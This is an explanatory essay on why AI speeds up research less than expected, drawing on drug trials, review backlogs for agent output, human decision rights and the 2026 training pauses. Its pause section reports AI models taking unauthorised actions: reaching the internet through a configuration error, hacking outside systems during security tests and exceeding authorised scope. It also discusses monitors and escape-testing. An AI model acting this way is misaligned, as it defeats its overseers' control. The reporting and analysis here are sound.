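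The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL, so the average is encouraging. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 mL between the groups, with a margin of error slightly larger than that, so the drug may work very well or hardly at all. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a similar American trial with a planned 60 patients, which could help make the estimate more precise.

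Phase 3 should be more informative. It will treat 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks each, and its main measure will be the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. If each centre recruits as quickly as in phase 2a, enrolment will take about 19 months. The last patient will finish treatment a year later, about 31 months after the start. Doubling the number of centres could cut enrolment to nine and a half months, but each patient would still need a year of treatment. Xu Zuojun, who leads the trial, expects three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval under favourable conditions.

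AI saved time only before the trials. Insilico says the industry usually takes two and a half to four years to find a drug candidate, and *TechBio 3.0* gives three to five. Insilico took 18 months, so it saved between one and three and a half years. If rentosertib reaches patients in 2029 or 2030, the whole project will have taken ten to eleven years, about 1.1 to 1.35 times as fast as it would have been without the saving. This estimate relies on the company's own account of its speed, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about such self-reported figures. For example, it puts the cost of finding the candidate at about $150,000, while Insilico gave $2.6 million in 2022.

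Insilico has since cut its average time to find a candidate to 13 months. Saving five months would shorten a project like rentosertib by only about 4%.

### Ten years with faster desk work

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years spent on desk work and seven on laboratory work and trials. If AI does the desk work 50 times as fast, that part takes about three weeks. The laboratory work and trials still take seven years, so the whole project takes 7.06 years, which is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

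Halving the laboratory and trial time instead would shorten the project to 6.5 years. The speedup from AI would be less than a factor of 1.4 if people already did some of the desk work while waiting for results, since that work doesn't lengthen the project.

### Choosing better candidates

The example assumes that AI speeds up the desk work but doesn't change which experiments are run. If AI also picked better drugs to test, it might save much more time, because by common estimates only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches approval. Ren and colleagues point out that a company that picks the wrong target may not find out until phase 2, years later.

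The expected time to the first approved drug is:

E = T + (1/q − 1) × g

T is the time a successful drug takes, q is the chance that a candidate succeeds, and g is the delay each failure adds. The average number of failures before the first success is 1/q − 1, which is nine when q is 10% and four when q is 20%.

In the invented example, a company that develops one drug at a time, with each failure taking the full ten years, would expect to wait 100 years for an approval. If it started a new candidate every year instead, each failure would delay approval by only one year, and the expected wait would fall to 19 years.

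| | One candidate at a time | A new candidate every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% success, ordinary desk work | 100 years | 19 years |
| 10% success, desk work 50 times as fast | 71 years | 16 years |
| 20% success, ordinary desk work | 50 years | 14 years |
| 20% success, desk work 50 times as fast | 35 years | 11 years |

Doubling the success rate saves more time than making the desk work 50 times as fast, whether or not the company overlaps its projects. The advantage is smaller when projects overlap, because each failure then causes less delay. Real failures also tend to end sooner than successes, which reduces the advantage further. No success rate can bring the wait below T, because even a project certain to succeed has to go through its trials.

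Nobody has yet shown that AI raises the success rate of drugs in trials. When Insilico published its phase 2a results in 2025, it acknowledged that no drug discovered with AI had got through all clinical testing. Finding out will take a long time. By a standard calculation, researchers would need results for about 200 drugs chosen with AI and 200 chosen without it to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. Insilico, which is unusually productive, nominated nine candidates in the first eight months of 2026.

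Quicker checks can be misleading. Ren and colleagues trained their software on data from before a certain date, then tested whether it could predict the targets that drug companies took up later. This measures how well the software predicts companies' choices, not whether those targets lead to drugs that work. Smith and colleagues had another AI model grade GPT-5's recipe designs in the first three rounds, but the best recipes came from designs with high and low grades alike. Results also improved in the next two rounds, when they selected designs at random.

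A commenter on Blekhman's article suggested a better test, which is to include a few low-ranked candidates in the same experiment as the favourites. A robot laboratory can run such a comparison in weeks, but comparing drugs in patients takes as long as the clinical trial.

### Shortening the trial itself

Trials can get an answer sooner by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the result patients care about. Lung fibrosis trials already use forced vital capacity, a measure of breathing, in this way. Testing whether rentosertib helps patients live longer would take years, whereas phase 3 measures their breathing over 52 weeks and phase 2a did so over 12.

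Blood tests could be quicker still. In phase 2a, a protein involved in making scar tissue tended to fall most in the patients whose breathing improved most. Insilico also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements such as gene activity. But a drug can improve a test result without making anyone live longer. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack more than doubled the death rate. Researchers would have to follow people for years to show that a lower reading on an ageing clock means a longer life, so a new surrogate saves little time in testing the drugs used to validate it.

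Simulation can help researchers decide what to test. Ren and colleagues used gene data from diseased lung cells to simulate what would happen if TNIK stopped working, and the result supported their choice of target. They still tested the drug in cells, mice, rats and people. A simulation could help a company drop a bad dose before the trial, but it probably wouldn't reveal a rare side effect with an unknown cause. The more a company relies on simulation instead of testing in patients, the more of these side effects will be found only after approval.

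A trial with more patients can detect a smaller effect, so it could in principle be shorter. Suppose that rentosertib's benefit builds up steadily over the 52 weeks of phase 3. After 12 weeks, the difference from placebo would be less than a quarter as large, and a trial would need about 19 times as many patients to detect it equally well, or around 6,000 instead of 320. At the recruitment rate estimated above, enrolling them would take 30 years. Even if enough hospitals took part to enroll them faster, a 12-week trial couldn't show whether the drug causes harm after six months.

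Companies can also run tests in parallel. The Phase 2a trial tested three doses at once against a single placebo group, which was much quicker than running three trials in a row. But this left only 18 patients on each dose. If the same patients had been split between one dose and placebo, the margins of error would have been about 30% narrower.

The phases could also overlap. Twenty-five months passed between the last patient's final visit in phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3. If Insilico had been ready to start phase 3 immediately, it could have saved about two years, roughly as much as AI saved in finding the drug. But it would have had to choose the dose before seeing which one worked best, and if the drug hadn't worked, many more patients would have taken it without benefit.

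## When people cannot check the work fast enough

An agent that writes software or mathematics doesn't have to wait for animal experiments, so it can produce results faster than people can check them. Suppose agents produce ten results a day and people can check four. The backlog grows by six a day, so after 20 days 120 results are waiting. Even if the agents then stopped, people would need another 30 days to check them all.

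Results wait longer to be checked as the backlog grows. Suppose agents produce 10 results a day and people can check four, in the order they arrive. A result from day 10 would wait 15 days, and one from day 20 would wait 30. If the agents doubled their output to 20 results a day, 320 would be waiting after 20 days, enough for 80 days of checking, and people would still approve no more than four a day.

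Slow checking causes more trouble when results build on each other. If nobody finds a mistake in a result from day 20 until day 50, the agents may have produced another 300 results by then, and someone has to work out which of them rely on the mistake.

Checking a result also means judging whether it is correct, new and worth having. Baking a loaf from an agent's bread recipe shows whether the recipe works, but a recipe that works every time might already be in a cookbook from the 1950s, or take six hours longer than one that tastes the same.

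Checking whether a result is new requires searching earlier work, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that an agent can't compare its result with an article behind a paywall. Judging whether a result is worth having is harder, because experts disagree. NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun.

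### The Purdue swarms

Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue, told groups of agents to make progress without stopping and had a backlog within a day. They assigned a topic, which could be as broad as a whole field, but supplied no scientific ideas. They told the agents to treat a publishable result as a milestone and keep working. A new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

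Everything ran on one machine. The earliest runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so that agents running one company's model could check work done with the other's. Four subscriptions cost $800 a month in total. At the companies' per-token prices, the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000.

Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks, the run had produced 45 potential papers and eight proposals for laboratory experiments on catalysts. The agents had written 22 of the papers in full. Nine more shared a single summary document, and the other 14 existed only as notes.

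Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing the 53 items at three working days each would take one person 159 working days, or more than seven months. They admit that three days is short for a careful check. The 14 drafts in one area of optimisation average 67 pages each, 937 in total. At a week each, the 53 items would take one person over a year.

Even so, the agents may have saved a great deal of time. A researcher who publishes four papers a year would need more than 11 years to produce 45. If the agents took a month, they worked about 135 times as fast. Adding seven and a half months of review reduces this to about 16 times, assuming that all 45 papers turn out to be correct, new and useful.

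Nobody knows yet how many will. The researchers have checked only part of the output and found no major scientific error in that part. Some results have proofs in Lean, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. Nobody has run the proposed laboratory experiments. Agents caught every error that the researchers know of, including some major ones, before any person looked. Since nobody reviewed the same material independently, we can't tell whether people would have caught those errors too, or how many others the agents missed.

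In one case the checking program was faulty. The agents had built a program that calculates limits on how good a solution to an optimisation problem can be, and produces evidence for them that a second program can check. They reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later discovered that the checking program accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old results passed, and a new attempt raised the number to 203. Nobody showed any of the limits to be false, but anyone who trusted the original checker would have accepted 81 results without valid evidence.

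### A much larger pile

OpenAI has since created a far bigger backlog. In September, it said the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 further open problems, and that a new advisory group of mathematicians would help coordinate their release. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by the model and presented them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026).

Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), so publication didn't mean that other mathematicians had accepted the results. One person who spent three working days on each of the 722 papers would need almost nine years to check them all. Many people can share the work, but for some problems only a handful of specialists may be able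 to judge whether an answer is new and important. Journals typically take nine to eighteen months from submission to publication, by a 2013 estimate. At that pace, a manuscript submitted on the day of the release would appear between July 2027 and April 2028.

Most scientists use AI on a much smaller scale and lose less time to checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Among those whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For example, a scientist who saves eight hours a week and spends three of them checking still gains five. The other 54% keep at least three quarters of the time they save. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI, but they suggest that checking usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it.

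### More changes than reviewers

Programmers have better records of checking because they routinely review each other's work. They submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

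By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61, so people were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Other changes at the company may have contributed to the rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that the tools increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

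The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The number of pull requests that got no human review grew faster than their share, because the total had tripled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the number rose from 39 to about 65, which was roughly as many per reviewer as before. People were doing about as much careful reviewing as before, but they approved much of the rest without comment or never looked at it.

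Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. Before the rise, nine out of ten changes with a written human review went through within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. For all changes together, the same measure peaked at 66 hours, then fell because the company let more of them skip careful review.

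There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would reveal a large increase in broken code, but they would miss a fault that hasn't caused trouble yet, or code that nobody can understand in two years. He and his colleagues regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound, because few companies are as keen on AI or provide it as generously.

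*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source software. The paper suggests that agents may get smaller, simpler jobs. Some pull requests may also merge faster because nobody examines them closely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Some people read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody looked at is probably below 61%.

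### From lines of code to finished software

Code in a merged pull request still has to be released before customers can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later stages. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

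| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of people at the next stage. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

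According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the 30% doesn't include any direct effect from agents that work alone, because they can't release software. Letting these agents release software would remove one of the human steps, along with a chance to stop a faulty release.

More software doesn't mean that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or people need longer to discover them.

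The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as the company admits, because lines of code are a poor measure of work. A programmer can often solve the same problem in 20 lines or 200, and the longer version is usually harder to check. Someone who improves a program by deleting 500 needless lines may add nothing to the count.

AI also makes it easy to do work that people had put off. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but probably nobody would have spent that long on it. The fixes were useful, but they didn't speed up a project that the company would otherwise have finished in 2030.

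When the amount of code grew at Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. A similar backlog has formed in software security. In the first weeks of a security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to repairing them. This backlog is dangerous because attackers can use a vulnerability until somebody repairs it.

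### Ways to check faster

If people can check four results a day and machines produce ten, people would have to check two and a half times as fast to keep up. Otherwise, machines would have to take over the parts of checking that now use 60% of the time people spend on each result. There are four main ways to reduce the human work.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Steps that don't follow from earlier ones | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim; whether the result is new or useful |
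| Automated tests | Failures that someone thought to test for | Other failures, and tests that measure the wrong thing |
| Review by another model | Many ordinary mistakes, at any hour | Mistakes that similar models share |
| Checking a random sample | How common mistakes are | Individual mistakes outside the sample |

Machine-checked proofs give the strongest assurance. In 2010, physicists published the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, and others relied on it for thirteen years before somebody found a gap in the proof. A new proof has now passed in the proof checker Lean, and the check also exposed some smaller inaccuracies. But writing a proof in Lean takes extra work, especially in fields with no library of checked results to build on. Gusev and Bernal Neira had to ration formal proofs because they used tokens that their agents could have spent on new results.

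Automated tests apply to many more kinds of work. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that agents save the most time where someone can define success in advance and a computer can test for it. People then check the test, especially if an agent wrote it, instead of every line. For example, in SPARK, a system that analyses images of tissue samples, software ran each piece of the agent's code on ten small images and sent back any error message so the code could be repaired. This can show that the code runs, but not that it measures anything useful to a patient.

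It is easy to test for the wrong thing when checking references. Software can confirm that an article exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. Models that search the web rarely invent articles, but Lotz and Wenzel report that between roughly a quarter and a half of these models' citations don't support the specific claim.

Another model can do some of this reading. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because its engineers had missed these bugs. But if engineers merge eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs per line, catching a third still leaves more than five times as many serious bugs as before. We also don't know from this test how many false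 alarms engineers would have had to investigate.

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If one reviewer misses two thirds of the bugs, nine independent reviewers would together miss fewer than 3%. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent votes. If that were true here, the nine reviewers would miss about 44% of the bugs. Using models from different companies should reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

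In controlled trials, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had deliberately put into manuscripts, so a model doesn't have to be very reliable to match them. But a good review doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as when the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues responded to criticism by adding caveats.

People can check a random sample instead of reading everything. With 120 results waiting, they could check 30 in seven and a half days. If they found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that no more than nine of the other 90 were faulty. That may be good enough for small improvements to a bread recipe, but not for work where one fault could bring down a hospital's computers, because the sample doesn't show which of the unchecked results are faulty.

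Gusev and Bernal Neira propose using samples to decide which kinds of results agents can review alone. Experts would measure and publish how often the agents' reviews are wrong, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. This seems sensible for work that people can easily undo. But new flagship models come out every couple of months, and each new test would take time that experts could spend on the backlog.

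Another proposal is to test whether people understand the work, instead of testing the results. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that code output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line had fallen. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They want independent auditors to pick important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, work on that piece would stop until they can.

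Such audits would give staff a reason to understand what their agents produce and would, by design, slow a company whose staff no longer understood it. They wouldn't find every bug, because a team can explain its design well and still miss a mistake in the code.

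## Decisions that people keep for themselves

Even after a bread recipe passes every check, someone at the bakery has to decide whether to sell the bread, approve putting the bakery's name on the label, and accept the blame if the label leaves out an allergen. A better AI agent wouldn't necessarily shorten these steps, because accuracy is only one reason people keep them for themselves.

### Better judgement and the right to decide

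People still make some decisions because their judgment is better than AI's. Anthropic thinks this is true, for now, of deciding which research problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. If agents become better than people at these decisions, a company that only wants good research will have no reason to keep asking a person.

Other decisions belong to a particular person, even if somebody else could make them well. A patient may refuse to join a drug trial for a bad reason or for no reason. If a hospital enrolled patients without asking them, because an AI system predicted they would say yes, they would not have consented, however accurate the predictions were.

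One way to tell whether a decision must stay with a person is to ask whether that person would still have to be consulted if everyone knew the AI would decide better. By this test, a baker could let the AI set the oven temperature, but a country could not let it decide an election. Anthropic notes that more intelligence doesn't allow a country to hold elections sooner than its constitution dictates.

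Many human steps combine judgement with a right to decide, and AI can take over much of the judgement.

| Human step | What AI could do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Estimate what each option would achieve | Whether a cheaper drug or a safer one matters more |
| Giving consent | Explain the risks and answer questions | The patient's yes or no |
| Accepting legal responsibility | Do the calculations and check them | Paying damages or losing a licence if they are wrong |
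| Authorising a risky action | Estimate the chance of failure | Whether the risk is worth taking |

Responsibility stays with people and companies because an agent has no money or licence to lose. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey every AI regulation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An engineer who could lose a licence over a document will want to read it before signing, and that takes time.

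People can also give up a right to decide, as an investor does by letting a fund manager trade. Whether they do depends on what the investor wants or what lawmakers allow. Better AI may persuade investors or lawmakers, but it can't make that choice for them.

### Ethics review and drug approval

Before researchers can test a drug on people, an ethics committee has to approve the plan. The committee protects participants, who take risks largely for the benefit of future patients. Under American regulations, it can approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks, the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the knowledge the study is likely to produce, the selection of participants is fair, and participants will give informed consent. The committee must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to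 the institution.

A full committee usually takes several weeks to review an application, and sometimes a few months. If it meets once a month, an application that arrives the day after a meeting waits a month to be discussed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, has 30 days to stop a proposed first trial in people, and researchers can apply to the committee and the FDA at the same time.

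After the trials, the company has to apply again before it can sell the drug. American law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works, and the FDA must also judge it safe enough for its intended use. These requirements protect patients, who cannot check for themselves whether a drug is safe and works. For most new drugs, the FDA aims to decide within about 12 months of the application, or eight if the drug could be a major improvement. The European regulator has 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions, and the European Commission then has up to 67 days to make the final decision.

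Regulators spend most of this time checking the company's data, and AI could help them do it faster. In 2025 the FDA launched a scheme that aims to decide on selected drugs in one to two months. But cutting approval from 12 months to one would shorten a ten-year project like rentosertib by only about 9%.

Someone would still have to decide how much liver damage is acceptable in return for slower scarring of the lungs. Two people can agree on all the probabilities and still choose differently, so better predictions won't settle the question.

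### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or help control medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the system, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot faults, avoid trusting it automatically, overrule it, and stop it with a button or something similar. This is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people who never see the system, such as job applicants.

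Article 14 sets no waiting time and doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. An employer could let a system sort job applications all night if people oversee it effectively. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. If only one qualified person works at night, a match made at 2 a.m. has to wait until a second is available to confirm it.

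These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### A decision every two hours

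The people who run most programming and research agents choose how often to step in. Suppose an agent can work for two hours before it needs a decision that only one manager can make, and the manager is available from nine to five every day. Even if the manager always answers at once, the agent gets its last decision at 5 p.m., works until seven and then waits 14 hours. It works ten hours a day, which is 1.25 times as long as a person with an eight-hour day, instead of three times as long. A job of 60 two-hour steps would take about eleven and a half days instead of five.

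If the manager took weekends off, the agent would wait 62 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning and work only 50 of the week's 168 hours.

| Arrangement | Agent's working hours per day |
|---|---|
| The manager decides every step | 10 |
| The manager approves three steps each evening | 14 |
| The agent can decide three in four steps itself | about 15 |
| The agent can decide nine in ten steps itself | about 19 |
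| Three people cover the day in shifts | 24 |

Batching means making several decisions at once. If the manager approves three steps at 5 p.m., the agent can work until 11 p.m., and eight steps would fill the night. Approving steps in advance is easy if they are independent. But if each step has two possible results and each decision depends on all the earlier results, the manager would need to prepare 255 decisions to cover all eight steps. The agent could work on other jobs overnight instead, but that wouldn't finish this one any sooner.

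Delegated limits let the agent decide within agreed bounds, for example when a step costs less than $200 and is easy to undo. The table is based on the assumption that decisions outside the limits come at random. Delegation takes little of the manager's time, but many small steps can add up to something the manager would never have approved. Fifty purchases at $199 come to almost $10,000, so the agent also needs a limit on its total spending.

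Covering every hour of the week in shifts lets the agent work through the night, but it takes at least 4.2 full-time staff. If each decision takes ten minutes, one agent needs only two hours of their attention a day, so shifts make sense mainly when the same people supervise many agents. The night staff also need enough knowledge and authority to refuse requests. If they approve everything to avoid waking the manager, the agent works the extra 14 hours without real supervision.

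The right arrangement depends on why a person makes the decision. If the reason is that an agent's judgment is untested, a company can widen the agent's limits as it gathers evidence that the agent judges well. Consent to treatment, however, belongs to the patient, so a colleague on the night shift cannot give it while the patient is asleep.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies stopped some of their own most capable agents, after agents in security tests had broken into other organisations' computers.

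OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each kind of work before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, and wanted time to secure its research environments and monitor more of what its models did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September.

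The pause in September was broader. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI found a problem with a research model on 20 September. The model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It then told teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but the models now practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

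OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic's pauses followed unauthorised actions by Claude during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. For example, Mythos 5 kept believing that it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

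| What stopped | When | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without live internet access |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; press reported the decision on 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
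| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, ending by 31 August | Resumed with new safeguards |
| Anthropic: high-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by early September; some environments had not |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January 2027 or later | Smaller research projects continue |

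*Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) reports that the environments Anthropic had not reopened were closed pending a manual review or an updated automatic monitor. Amodei says that no incident prompted the company's later delay to pretraining, and that Anthropic instead wanted more time to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also recently paused general releases of its most capable new models.

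OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, but some research continued during the first one. The company says its new security requirements have caused "great cost and delays". It also estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much compute as running it, so some of the delay continues after a pause ends.

The companies chose when to stop and restart. In August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a pause less than two weeks after OpenAI announced one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

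### A fourteen-day wait

Anthropic is trying out a fixed delay. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The model can still work on safety and security during this time, while people study how it behaves. Amodei wants a law that would require waits of about 60 to 90 days for models that are a large step forward, and let a regulator extend them.

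A 14-day wait would set Anthropic back only slightly. METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. At that rate, even giving up all AI help for 14 days would set the company back by about a week at its current pace. The actual delay should be shorter, because older models can keep working during the wait. The same wait would set back a future company further if AI did almost all of its research.

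In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by a year to a year and a half.

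### Whether to remove the delays

Delays can cause deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing down, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI leads to a drug that prevents 100,000 deaths a year, getting that drug six weeks later would mean about 11,500 more deaths. People rarely blame a regulator for such deaths, because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved.

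But a six-week delay in training a model won't necessarily delay a cure by six weeks, since other work can continue. The delay may also prevent a disaster. In this example, if the disaster would kill a million people, reducing its chance by at least 1.2 percentage points would save more lives than delaying the cure by the full six weeks would lose. Nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence, which is a large part of why people disagree.

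Competition makes waiting harder. American officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that a slowdown would give China a decisive advantage, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Companies also worry about domestic rivals. In February, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A typical lead lasts only about seven weeks, so even a six-week delay can lose a company its lead.

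Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* presents the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for new DNA techniques, as a somewhat encouraging precedent. But it casts doubt on whether commercial rivals will hold back as readily, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

People who want to keep the delays worry about how much an agent can do before anyone reacts. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A thousand agents each taking one action a minute could take 60,000 actions in that hour. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes an Anthropic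 monitor that can block an action before it happens and end the task. It can do this only if it detects the danger. A company can therefore have software stop an agent immediately and a person decide whether it may continue.

People can keep a decision for themselves only as long as they understand the agent well enough to decide, and can still stop it if they disagree with it. Anthropic warns that small faults in today's models could grow as models build their successors, until people lose control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* adds that operators might become unable to understand a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system.

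In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable AI, so that institutions and safety research could keep up. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end a pause, and who would settle disputes. Anthropic compares this to arms control but expects it to be harder, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

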